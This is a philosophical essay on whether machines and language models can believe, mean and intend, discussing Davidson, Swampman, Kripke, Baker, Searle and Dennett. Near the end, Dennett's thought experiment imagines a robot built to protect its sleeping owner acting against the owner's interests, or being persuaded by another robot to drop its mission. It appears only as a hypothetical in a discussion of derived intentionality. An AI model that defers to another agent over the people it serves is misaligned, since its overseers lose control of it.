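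A follower of Davidson can reply that nothing in a narrow system settles what its beliefs are about. Suppose the squares of a noughts-and-crosses grid are numbered 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Each row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three of the digits do. Noughts and crosses therefore has the same structure as a game in which two players take turns to claim digits, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. A program that stores only which of nine items each side has taken, and which eight sets of three win, can play either game. Nothing in the program determines whether it believes that it has taken the centre square or that it has taken the number 5. A human player knows which game she is playing because she has other beliefs, such as that squares have neighbours and that 5 is less than 9.

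Someone who thinks that narrow systems have beliefs could accept this and say that the program's belief is only about the structure the two games share. Chess has a much richer structure, and a robot that watched a real board and moved wooden pieces would also have some connection with them. It might have beliefs with thin contents that we have no good words for. Davidson said something similar about the middle of the range. But even if a chess program has such beliefs, it does not believe that it is winning in the sense that the father believes he is.

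### Systems with broad knowledge and language

Large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text, are not narrow in this way. They can explain how winning a war differs from winning at cards, what a convention is, and why people play games when nothing is at stake. If a traveller asks about the 8.30 flight from Turin, a model can tell her that nine o'clock will be too late and that a strike may ground the plane, though nobody programmed these answers individually. Insofar as step 4 of the chess argument and the timetable example concern the range of a system's information and how well it connects, they give little reason to exclude a language model.

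The language requirement does not obviously exclude a language model either. It can say where the boy in the story will look for his chocolate, so it does better on that test than most three-year-olds. But Davidson would not have considered the right words sufficient. He remarked that someone could train a mouse with suitable vocal cords to say "cheese", and that the mouse would mean nothing by it. A language model uses words in far more varied and coherent ways, but Davidson also thought that words get their meaning from a speaker's interactions with the things they are about.

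The first two steps of the chess argument may still exclude some systems that know a great deal. Suppose engineers join a language model to an ordinary chess program. The program chooses the moves, and the model chats with the opponent. When asked why it moved its knight, the system says it wanted to win and saw a chance to attack the king. But the model made up this explanation afterwards and had no influence on the move. Davidson holds that a belief and a desire explain an action only if they cause it. So even if this system understands winning, it did not move the knight for the reason it gives. A model that chose its own moves by thinking about the game would be a better candidate for acting on a belief and a desire.

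Step 5 is harder to meet. It is fairly easy to build a system whose ends compete. The delivery robot weighs speed against safety, and developers train language models both to help people and to refuse dangerous requests, two aims that sometimes conflict. Researchers can also measure whether a system's preferences are stable. But Davidson said that ordinary desires change with experience and grow stale. This can't be true of every desire, since a mother may spend forty years wanting her missing son to come home. Still, a creature whose desires never changed, whatever happened to it, would be very unlike us.

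If a model's parameters stay fixed after training, it starts each conversation with the same dispositions, unless it has kept notes from earlier ones. A model with such notes might stop attempting a task after failing at it twenty times. It might no longer want to do the task, or it might only expect to fail again. One way to find out is to tell it that the cause of the failures is gone. A person who had lost the desire to do the task would not try again even after hearing this. So if the model then pursues the task as persistently as it did at first, the failures changed its expectations and not its desires.

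## Must a machine have learned from the world to mean anything?

A language model comes closer than a timetable program to having the many connected attitudes that Davidson required. But he also required the right connections between a system's words and the things they seem to be about. In *Turing's Test* he argued that a machine could answer every question sensibly in English and still mean nothing by its answers.

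### Two changes to Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes.

Davidson sympathised with Turing's decision to hide the computer from the interrogator. If his best friend turned out to have hatched from an egg, or to be made of silicon, he would not conclude that his friend couldn't think. But he thought Turing's game put too much weight on strategy. A pebble that gave no replies might do quite well, because the interrogator might take it for a truculent woman. At the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, based on Turing's game, a program called PC Therapist convinced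 five of the ten judges that it was human. According to Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), it did so by being whimsical, which hid how little sense its conversation made. A machine might also think even if anyone could tell it from a person.

Davidson's first change was therefore to have the interrogator question one object alone and decide whether it is thinking. Suppose its replies are grammatical, fit the questions and seem to show knowledge of the world, and the interrogator learns that nobody is typing them. The replies can't be an accident, so somebody's knowledge must be responsible for them. It is still unclear whether the object itself is thinking, because a programmer who knew what the words stood for might have given it only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator would then be right to find meaning in the replies,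 but that meaning would come from the programmer.

To find out what people mean, we usually either see that they are people and assume that they learned their language as people do, from the things around them and from other speakers, or watch what they say in which circumstances, like the interpreter who works out what "Es regnet" means. We can do neither when all we have is typed answers. Davidson objected that Turing's test leaves out too much of what we can observe from outside, not that it considers only what we can observe from outside.

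His second change was to bring the object into view, so that the interrogator can check whether it says "It's raining" when both of them can see the rain. The object needs some sort of body, because it has to respond to many of the things the interrogator notices, and the interrogator has to be able to see it respond. It doesn't need human sense organs, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted people by other means. But Davidson thought that large differences in perception, size or movement would limit how well we could communicate with the object, and so what it could think.

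### Dogs and cogs

Suppose the object now says "That's a dog" whenever there is a dog in front of it, and uses its other words equally well. If a person did this, we would assume she had learned the word through experience of dogs. Davidson thought we could not assume this about a computer. Its engineers may have given it a camera and programmed it to produce the sentence when a dog is in range. The only knowledge of dogs that played a part in its history may be the engineers'.

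He supported this with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A man has never seen or heard of dogs, but he has met creatures that look exactly like them, which Davidson called "cogs". The man calls these creatures "dogs". When he meets a real dog he says "That's a dog", just as we would, but he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. He is disposed to say the same things as we are, and his word differs in meaning only because of his past. Davidson concluded that a computer with no experience of dogs can't mean *dog* by "dog", and that "Thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort."

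The example proves less than this. The man in it means something by "dog", and his past determines what he means, but the computer, on Davidson's view, may mean nothing. Davidson needs the further claim that a machine's word gets no meaning from what the machine is merely built to respond to. Someone could reply that the computer's word means "dog or cog", because its camera reacts to dogs and would also react to cogs.

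Davidson admitted that he didn't know exactly what kind of history is necessary, and he relied on clear cases. For example, nobody born long after the American Civil War can remember it, however much they have heard about it. In "Representation and Interpretation" he wrote that a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must "somehow" trace back to samples of them. An artefact can meet this condition if it can learn and has learned from the world. We can often guess a person's past by looking at them, but we can't do this with a machine, so understanding it would take longer because we would have to observe some of its history.

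Spending years near dogs would not be enough for a machine. If its program never changed, it would say "That's a dog" in its tenth year for the same reason as on its first day, and the dogs it had encountered in between would have contributed nothing.

### No evidence, or no meaning?

An interrogator who lacks evidence that a machine means anything has not shown that it means nothing. In Turing's game, the interrogator also sees only typed words from the woman, yet she means what she types. So the typed test can't show that a machine's words have no meaning for it. The history requirement is stronger than the claim that evidence is lacking, since it implies that a machine with the wrong past would mean nothing even if nobody could tell. Davidson makes both claims in his remarks about the computer and the dog, saying first that the computer *can't* mean dog and then that there is *no reason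 to think* it means anything.

He connected them because he thought meaning was essentially public. Gross (2012) explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that Davidson held that the evidence available to a radical interpreter exhausts the facts about meaning. On this view, if two interpretations fit all of this evidence equally well, no further fact makes one of them right. It would follow that a machine's words have no meaning if no interpreter could ever find any in them. But the evidence includes everything an interpreter could observe, not only what comes through a keyboard. Gross doubts that an interpreter's evidence is all there is, since psychologists and neuroscientists use evidence about language that is not open to ordinary observation.

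Writers who apply Davidson to present AI disagree in the same way. Akoğlan points out that language models learn only from words and have no hardware for experiencing the world, but concludes only that it is hard to tell whether they think. Astapova-Vyazmina (2026), writing in the Ukrainian journal *Philosophical Thought*, comes closer to the stronger claim and argues that an AI without a history and a causal connection to a shared world risks remaining a "semantic zombie".

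### Triangulation

Davidson also had an account of how a history gives words their content. Suppose a toddler says "dog" as a dog walks past. The dog caused her to say it, but so did the light from its coat, a pattern on her retinas and activity in her nerves. Her response alone doesn't show which of these her word is about. Now suppose her father sees the dog, hears her and says "Yes, a dog." Their retinas and nerves are different, but if we trace the causes of their responses back, they meet at the dog. Davidson called this "triangulation", after the surveyor's method of locating something by sighting it from two places.

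The father also makes it possible for the toddler to be wrong. If she says "dog" when a fox appears, he can tell her it isn't one. Davidson thought that if she had nobody to disagree with, she could not distinguish between something being a dog and seeming like one to her.

In *Davidson’s Externalism and Swampman’s Troublesome Biography*, Leclerc (2005) distinguishes three situations that Davidson described in this way. Two creatures without language may react to the same thing and come to associate it with each other's reactions. A child may learn from people who already speak. Or two adults with no shared language may work out what each other's words mean. A machine could be in any of these situations if it could respond to both the thing and the other creature.

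Triangulation may not settle as much as Davidson hoped. The toddler and her father are both responding to the dog, but also to the side of it that faces them and to the light in the street, so their shared response may not single out the dog. It is also unclear why a mistake needs a second person. Someone living alone might take a sack for a dog, walk up to it and discover her mistake. Davidson's answer would rest on his unproved claim that the idea of a mistake comes only from communication.

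### Swampman

Davidson's best-known example of a creature with no history comes from his 1987 paper "Knowing One's Own Mind". Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, goes to his house and writes essays on radical interpretation, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the word, and has no thoughts at all. In "Representation and Interpretation" Davidson added that the problem is Swampman's lack of a past, not his strange origin. According to Leclerc, Davidson also said that Swampman needs time.

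Leclerc uses Roderick Chisholm's idea of a "rooted" property to explain what is missing. A thing can have a rooted property only if it also exists at some other time. Being divorced is an example. A perfect replica of a divorced man is not divorced, because the replica was never married. Remembering someone and recognising a friend are also rooted, so Davidson seems to be right about those. It is less obvious that thinking there is a house ahead is rooted.

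Many philosophers think that Swampman would have thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists". They can point out that the easiest way to predict that he will turn in at Davidson's gate is to suppose that he wants to go home and believes that he lives there. Leclerc asks how we could explain what Swampman does on his first day if he has no such attitudes. Davidson could appeal to the designers' beliefs and desires in the case of the heat-seeking missile, but nobody designed Swampman.

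The example also conflicts with Davidson's own method. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes his interpreter as restricted to behaviour. Swampman and Davidson would hold the same sentences true in the same circumstances, so the interpreter would give their words the same meanings. The method would therefore assign meanings to the words of a creature that, according to Davidson, means nothing. Lepore and Ludwig noticed this conflict, but *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* argues that it goes deeper than they realised, because the example sets two incompatible accounts of meaning against each other. Both accounts tie the meaning of words to how suitable people respond to them, but in one, meaning depends on how people *could* respond, and in the other, on how they *did*.

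Some critics think that Davidson added history to his theory late. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, replies that Davidson's account of meaning was always historical and social. This suggests a way to ease the conflict. An interpreter in a foreign village assumes that people learned their words from the things around them, and she is nearly always right. Their present behaviour is good evidence of their past. The assumption is false of Swampman, so she would misinterpret him without having reasoned badly. But on this reading, present behaviour is not enough for meaning, and an ideal interpreter would also have to know about the past.

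Swampman also poses a problem for Davidson's view of mind and body. Davidson held that two events can't be alike in every physical respect and differ mentally, yet he thought that he and his physical replica would differ mentally. He compared thoughts with sunburn. Two patches of skin might be in the same condition, but only the one that the sun burned is sunburnt. Leclerc replies that thoughts, unlike skin, are about things. A better defence may be to count a person's surroundings among the physical facts on which thoughts depend, as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim suggested. If we include the past as well, Davidson and Swampman do differ physically, because different things have happened to them. But then what someone thinks depends on more than the present state of their brain.

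### Thinking without contact

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some thoughts require causal contact with their objects but denies that thinking in general does. Suppose scientists build a robot, Robo-John, that responds to everything just as an ordinary man, John, would. Kuczynski agrees that when Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he may not be referring to Plato, because he lacks the right causal connection to him. But this shows only that there is something Robo-John can't think about.

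Kuczynski compares him with a brain in a vat that receives the same signals as an ordinary brain. Such a brain can't think about Socrates or water, but it can dream, and someone who dreams of unicorns is thinking even though unicorns don't exist. If you discovered that you were such a brain, you would conclude that your idea of Socrates was empty, but you would still know what a leg is, because you would know what legs do, and you would be as good at mathematics as before.

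He then considers someone who insists that without causal contact the brain can't grasp any propositions. If this were true, he thinks, we would have to stop defining intelligence as the ability to see how propositions bear on one another, because an exact copy of Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid. The alternative is to say that the brain grasps propositions that don't involve any particular things, such as the purely existential proposition that there is a four-legged creature chasing another.

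This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a machine can't think merely because it can't mean *dog*, but it may not refute the history requirement. The brain in the vat has received signals from something for years, so Davidson could say that it has thoughts about whatever produces them, just as the man who met cogs has thoughts about cogs. People who dream of unicorns have usually seen horses and horns, or at least pictures of them. A counterexample would need a brain with no history at all, which is the Swampman case again.

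The example of the leg has a similar weakness. To know what a leg does, you need other concepts, such as walking and the ground. If these were connected only with one another, they might fit a different subject, just as a program for noughts and crosses might be playing a game about numbers. Mathematics is a harder case for Davidson because numbers don't cause anything, so nobody's understanding of them can depend on causal contact with numbers. He could say that we learn number words by counting things we can see, but it doesn't follow that every thinker must learn them this way.

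### Does human text provide a history?

The programmer in Davidson's argument connects words with things but gives the machine only connections between words. Developers instead train a language model to predict the next word in human writing, so its use of "dog" depends on what people have written about dogs. Most of those people had encountered dogs, so the model's word can trace back to dogs "somehow". Most people who talk about squid have likewise learned about them from others.

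But Davidson also thought that nobody understands a language without many connections between their words and their own experiences. Leclerc reports that Davidson allowed that we don't learn every word in the presence of the thing it names, but held that the words we do learn this way "anchor language to the world". A girl who has only read about squid has still seen water, arms and fish, whereas a model that has learned only from text has learned no words in the presence of the things they name.

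We need to distinguish what a model's words mean from whether the model means anything by them. Davidson allowed that a machine's replies could be meaningful even though the machine meant nothing by them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that existing theories of human language already show chatbots' words to be meaningful. They point out that people's words can mean something other than what they have in mind. If I say "turn left" while thinking of the right-hand turn, "left" still means *left*. So a chatbot's words could be meaningful whether or not it has anything in mind.

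Saul Kripke's account of names suggests one way for models to inherit meaning. You can refer to Einstein even if all you believe about him is that he invented the atomic bomb, which is false. You got the name from someone who got it from someone else, and the chain leads back to Einstein. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that models' words could refer in a similar way, because models receive "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". But Kripke also held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues against Mandelkern and Linzen that a model can't join the chain if it can't have this intention.

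Steffen Koch has argued that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build models to use words as the texts they learned from use them. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training treats the texts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about anything. He compares this with counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where it makes no difference what the philosophers meant. The comparison seems unfair, because a count of "and" would not enable anyone to use the name "Kant" correctly in new sentences, and Wheeler himself thinks that training gives a model an implicit grasp of meaning. He also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence.

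### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, test the view that models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. If this view is right, any meaning in a model's text must derive from the meaning of human text. They test it using names that a model has invented, since such a name can't have reached the model through a chain of earlier uses.

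Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. If a photocopier copies a page about Shakespeare by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A program that picks single words at random from a collection of texts would also copy meaningful words, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would have no more meaning than one the wind had blown into the sand. If a slightly better program swapped the name in a real sentence to produce "Plato was born in 1564", the result would be false but meaningful, because the program kept the original's structure. They think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

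Invented names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, make up a new name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played an important part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine asking a model to draw a new picture with typed characters and name its parts. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist yet.

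Lederman and Mahowald consider other ways human intentions might give these names their reference. Models seem able to produce meaningful text without the later training in which people rate their answers, which some philosophers think is the crucial step. Nor does the reference seem to depend on a user intending the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, since the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if the same request had come by chance from a program that generates random prompts. It also doesn't seem to be enough that readers learn something from the text. If a species of frog made a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but we wouldn't think the croak meant *rain*.

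If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, it could name someone just as a person does, and there would be no puzzle. Interpretationists can say that the model has these attitudes if the attitudes explain its behaviour well enough, so Lederman and Mahowald take invented names to be some evidence that models have them. They admit that someone could instead deny that the new names mean anything.

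Someone who thinks models are like libraries has another reply. "Marion Starlight" appeared in a description made up of old words, and models have learned from many texts in which people introduce a name and go on using it. If a program can inherit the structure of a sentence, perhaps a model can inherit this practice too. The old words would pick out Robespierre, and the practice would attach the new name to him. Kripke's account requires whoever introduces a name to intend it to refer to someone, so this reply needs a different account of naming. But it shows that a name can be new even if some of what fixes its reference is old.

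Davidson could not accept the argument as it stands. If Swampman invented a name for Robespierre, he would be as convincing as ChatGPT, and Davidson would still deny that Swampman meant anything by the name. The argument can persuade only someone who already thinks well-explained behaviour is enough for having attitudes.

### Reference by design

Wheeler was replying to Koch, but his own view offers another explanation of invented names. He shares an email account and the name Samuel with his son, so a message from the bank to "Samuel" may be meant for either of them. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, yet each message is about only one of them because of how the bank's employees and programmers set up the system. Similarly, a thermostat's display can correctly report a temperature that nobody has thought of. Wheeler thinks a model's words can refer in a similar way because its designers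 intended it to produce true and relevant answers, and succeeded.

On this view, an accidental duplicate of a language model would not say anything true, because nobody would have designed it or trained it on people's writing. Wheeler's verdict on this "swamp-LLM" agrees with Davidson's on Swampman.

Lederman and Mahowald had already objected to explanations of this kind. If two teams built the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot, it seems odd that only the chatbot's invented names should refer. But they also think that a sentence in the sand has meaning if a person wrote it and none if the wind did, even when the two look the same. Perhaps the origin of a model's words can make the same difference. The more serious limitation is that design could give a model's words a reference without the model meaning anything by them, just as the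 thermostat doesn't think about the temperature.

### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that words can have meaning without referring to anything. On their view, as Lederman and Mahowald summarise it, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Language models represent many such relations, so their words could be meaningful even though the models have never perceived what the words refer to.

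It is plausible that words like "although" and "therefore" get their meaning from their relations to other words, and such relations explain how a model can tell you that a sister is a sibling. But Davidson thought that meaning involves knowing the conditions in which sentences are true. You could learn every connection between "wet", "dry" and "slippery" and still not know whether this floor is wet. It is also unclear whether relations between words are enough to determine what a whole set of words is about.

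The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi goes further in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, arguing that models construct "a representational world within" instead of referring to the world. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Shane Denson objects that it is hard to make sense of AI systems creating their own worlds, detached from the experience we share. He draws on Davidson's argument that we have no good reason to call something a language if we could never translate it into ours. We understand a model's remarks about dogs by connecting them with dogs. If those remarks belonged to a separate world, it would be hard to explain why they are so often useful in ours.

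### Cameras, bodies and consequences

A camera would connect some of a model's words to what is in front of it, but Davidson's computer has a camera too and might still mean nothing by "dog". How the model learned to use the camera matters more. If developers train it on captioned photographs of dogs, real dogs have affected the model through the photographs. This is closer to a history of encounters than training on text is, and people can learn what an okapi is from a picture. A body would let the machine approach things, move them and respond when someone pointed. Akoğlan suggests that a robot with senses and movement might meet Davidson's conditions, as might a model that combines language with vision and other abilities.

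Suppose the delivery robot calls every shiny floor "wet". A porter tells it that the floor in front of it is only polished. It drives across, its wheels grip, and from then on it distinguishes polished floors from wet ones. The robot and the porter have responded to the same floor and to each other, and the robot has corrected a mistake. Now suppose an engineer gives a second robot, on its first day, the program the first robot ended up with. The two robots behave identically at first, but on Davidson's view only the first could mean *wet* by "wet". The second robot will soon have a history of its own if it can also learn, but otherwise it will never meet his condition, however well it deals with floors.

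The engineer might also copy the first robot's memory into a hundred new ones. The new robots have never encountered a wet floor, but unlike Swampman, they use the word correctly because of floors that the first robot crossed, not by coincidence. Davidson said only that thoughts must trace back "somehow" to suitable samples, which may allow for this. In "Representation and Interpretation" he also wrote as if a molecule-by-molecule copy of a real person, much like Art, would think and feel. The question matters for language models because companies run many copies of each one, and each copy has whatever history training provided only if copying preserves it.

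A model may not need a robot body to share a world with us. Suppose it edits a computer program, runs it, gets an error message and tries again while a programmer watches. Both are responding to the same file, and either can turn out to be wrong about it. If training on many such attempts changes how the model uses the word "file", the model has learned the word partly from files. On Davidson's terms, it might then mean something by "file" long before it means anything by "dog".

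## Are a machine's intentions its own or its designer's?

Suppose the delivery robot meets all of Davidson's conditions. It has many connected beliefs and desires, and it learned its words by dealing with floors, parcels and porters. Some philosophers would still deny that it intends to deliver anything, because they believe that an agent must be able to think of itself as "I" and that no machine can. Others would say that the aim of delivering the parcel belongs to the robot's designers.

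### The missing millionaire

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued as follows.

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Having this perspective means being able to think about oneself as oneself, and not only as whoever has a certain name or fits a certain description. Baker imagines that kidnappers hit J. Johnson, a New York millionaire, on the head and leave him in Vermont, where he can't remember who he is. From the newspapers he learns that the missing J. Johnson is rich, but he doesn't believe that he himself is rich. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is rich and that J. Johnson is not. He can believe that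 J. Johnson is rich without believing that he himself is, and vice versa, so these are different beliefs, although both are about the same man.

This difference affects what people do. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) retells an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket. The shopper believes someone is making a mess, but he stops and checks his own cart only when he thinks "*I* am making a mess".

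Baker adopts Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to have and endorse a thought such as "I shall do it". One need not put the thought into words, but it must be in the first person. If Johnson thought only that J. Johnson should go home to New York, he would stay on the farm. Intentions also rest on other beliefs about oneself. When Woodrow Wilson intended to make the world safe for democracy, he had to believe that he himself could influence other countries, and that his own future was not already fixed regardless of what he intended.

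Baker allows, for the sake of argument, that computers have states with propositional content, so her objection would apply even to a machine with many beliefs. If she is right, a machine can't lie, make a promise or be malicious, because these all require intentions.

### Can a program produce a first person?

When a computer prints "I am in state S", its "I" refers to the computer, just as "me" refers to the bottle on a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". Baker thinks that a computer's "I" is just another name for it, and that names allow a mistake people can't make when they think of themselves as "I". A woman who says "I have heartburn" may be having a mild heart attack instead, but she can't be right about the heartburn and wrong about whose it is. By contrast, a computer called Q might answer questions about "Q" correctly but give the facts about another computer, R, whenever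 a question called for an answer with "I".

Baker also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective. A program applies rules to the information it receives, and no rule leads from facts about a certain person to the thought that one *is* that person. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker reasons that if people who already think of themselves as "I" have no rule for extending such knowledge, there can't be a rule for acquiring the ability to think of oneself as "I".

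Neither argument seems to show that a machine must lack the perspective. Computer Q misuses a word, but small children also sometimes say "you" when they mean themselves, and they aren't confused about whose stomach hurts. The Oedipus case shows that we can't infer who we are from facts that leave out the first person. But nobody learns to think of herself by collecting facts about a certain person and concluding that she is that person. If people get the ability in some other way, perhaps through how their bodies and brains develop, engineers might be able to build it into a machine or let it develop through training.

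### Berkich's reply

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) points out that Baker's stated conclusion is weaker than her title. If machines lack a first-person perspective, they are not agents now, but they might become agents later. To show that computers can't act, Baker needs the premise that every machine anyone could build necessarily lacks that perspective. She answers those who hope better hardware will supply it by saying that computers are always open to the kind of mistake that Q makes. Berkich concentrates on her argument about programs.

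In his view, that argument relies on too narrow an idea of programming. He compares this idea to a wind-up toy car that came with notched plastic disks. Each disk made the car follow a different route, so the car could do only what someone had cut into the disk. But a machine with sensors gets information that no programmer gave it, as if the toy car could cut new notches when it met an obstacle. Other machines learn by trial and error, and some programs write further programs.

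Berkich rejects the premise that forming intentions requires a full first-person perspective. He doesn't claim that anyone knows how to program such a perspective, and he thinks it would be rash for a roboticist to say that there is something it is like to be her robot. He points to Davidson's account, on which it is enough that a pro-attitude towards some result and a belief about how to bring it about cause the action in the right way. These conditions don't mention "I". The agent must believe *of* the one who is acting that the action will have this result, but Berkich thinks this requires the agent only to represent itself, not to be self-conscious. He gives the example of Thog, a caveman who would lose seconds, and probably his life, if he had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing it. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground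 around them, compared possible routes and chose one, which Berkich counts as a very crude kind of intention.

The example of Thog is less damaging than it looks, because Baker never required the thought to be a sentence that takes time to recite. Berkich's account of the belief has a more serious problem. Suppose Perry's shopper sees a man with a leaking bag in a mirror and doesn't recognise himself. He believes of that man, who is himself, that he is making a mess, and he walks on. So a belief that merely happens to be about oneself isn't enough to explain action. Berkich needs a state that is more closely tied to the agent but doesn't require self-consciousness.

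### A self-locating state

Such a state may be fairly easy to build. The delivery robot could be number 7 in a fleet and have lost the record of its own number during a repair. Suppose the control room then tells the whole fleet that robot 7 is leaking coffee. Our robot stores this message and avoids corridors where robot 7 might have left a puddle. When its own tray sensor registers a leak, it stops and calls for a porter.

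The message and the sensor reading are about the same robot and the same leak, but only the reading makes the robot stop. The reading doesn't need to name the robot, because the sensor is on this robot's tray and its signal goes to this robot's wheels. We might say that the reading locates the leak *here*, while the message locates it wherever robot 7 is. The reading plays the same role for the robot as "I am making a mess" plays for the shopper.

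We need to distinguish what our robot believes about itself as itself from what it believes about itself under a name to explain why the sensor reading made it stop and the message did not. If the robot has beliefs at all, it believed that robot 7 was leaking before it believed that it was itself leaking. So Baker was wrong to write that we never need this distinction for a computer.

Baker could answer that the robot is at the centre of its own map but has no concept of itself. But Berkich explains that Baker later distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and many animals have, from a robust one, which only persons have. A dog who wants a bone and remembers where she buried it will dig there. She reasons from her own point of view without needing a concept of herself. On this view the dog is a minimal agent, and Berkich suggests that a robot might be one too.

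Someone with only a rudimentary perspective can't think about themselves as the one who has certain thoughts and aims. The porter can wonder whether she is becoming too cautious about the stairs, but a robot that only stops when its tray leaks can't ask this kind of question. Children, however, grow from the rudimentary perspective into the robust one, and Berkich complains that Baker doesn't explain how. Until someone does, it is hard to be confident that no machine could make the same change.

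Language models use "I" fluently, but this use seems easy to alter. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to take "I" to refer to different things, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a single running instance, or a whole family of related models. Baker might say that "I" is behaving here like a name, which can be reassigned at will. But people also disagree about whether they are bodies, souls or streams of memory, and someone can change her mind about this without doubting that she is the one with the headache. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) similarly allows that a model's "I" may refer to the system all along, even if the model's descriptions of itself vary with how a question is put.

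*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) sets a stricter condition. It accepts that a system can model itself, refer to itself and keep records of its past, but holds that a true first person exists only where "I" picks out the process that will inherit the consequences of what happens. This is a condition on conscious experience. It would apply to intention too only if an agent had to be conscious to settle on a plan and carry it out, and neither Bratman's theory nor Hume's obviously requires that.

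### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle's objection is about where a machine's states get their meaning. A shopping list is about butter only because somebody uses it to remember butter. Searle calls this derived intentionality. He thinks the shopper's thought about butter has original, or intrinsic, intentionality, because nobody else has to give it meaning. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that the meaning of language derives from the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

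In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People pass him questions in Chinese characters, and he uses the rules to match them with other characters, which he passes back. The people outside receive sensible answers, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. He thinks putting the room inside a robot would not help. Some of the characters might then come from a camera, and others might move the robot's arms, but the man would still be matching symbols that mean nothing to him. A functionalist will reply that the man is only one part of the system.

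Searle thought a machine could think, because he regarded human beings as machines of a kind. He also accepted that an artefact with the right physical powers could think. But he denied that a program could supply those powers by itself.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates derived intentionality with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size, weight and material puts the machine into a certain state, Q. If a worthless disk puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake, but only because its owners wanted it to detect quarters. In Panama, the quarter-balboa coin was for many years indistinguishable from a quarter to such machines. If someone moves the machine there and its new owners choose it for accepting balboas, Q then indicates balboas and an American quarter counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

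Searle and Fodor would agree with all this. They would add that people are different, because there is a fact about what a person's thoughts mean that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Dennett denies this difference.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You can sleep in a capsule until 2401, but something has to protect and power it for four hundred years. A well-chosen building could do this, but it couldn't move if someone decided to run a motorway through the site. So you build a huge robot, put the capsule inside, and give the robot the ultimate goal of keeping you alive.

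You will be asleep, so you can't direct the robot. It has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans. Other people may build such robots too, and yours will need to judge when to compete with them and when to cooperate. It will set subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. It might act against your interests, for instance if another robot persuaded it to give up its mission for a different one.

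Dennett takes Searle and Fodor to hold that the robot, however clever, has only derived intentionality because you built it for your own purposes. He replies that our own intentionality is then derived too. Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Natural selection shaped our brains because they helped genes to persist, just as you designed the robot to help you persist. Our interests can diverge from those of our genes, as the robot's can from yours, and we can ignore the "purpose" for which we evolved. Dennett thinks that if our purposes can be our own despite this origin, we can't deny the robot its own purposes because of its origin.

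The obvious reply is that you had a plan for the robot, whereas genes don't want anything and natural selection had no plan for us. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he holds that it still favours some designs over others for reasons, as when it favoured hearts because they pumped blood and not because they made a rhythmic sound. Because the purposes of our thoughts were never written down anywhere, he thinks there is sometimes no fact about exactly what those thoughts mean.

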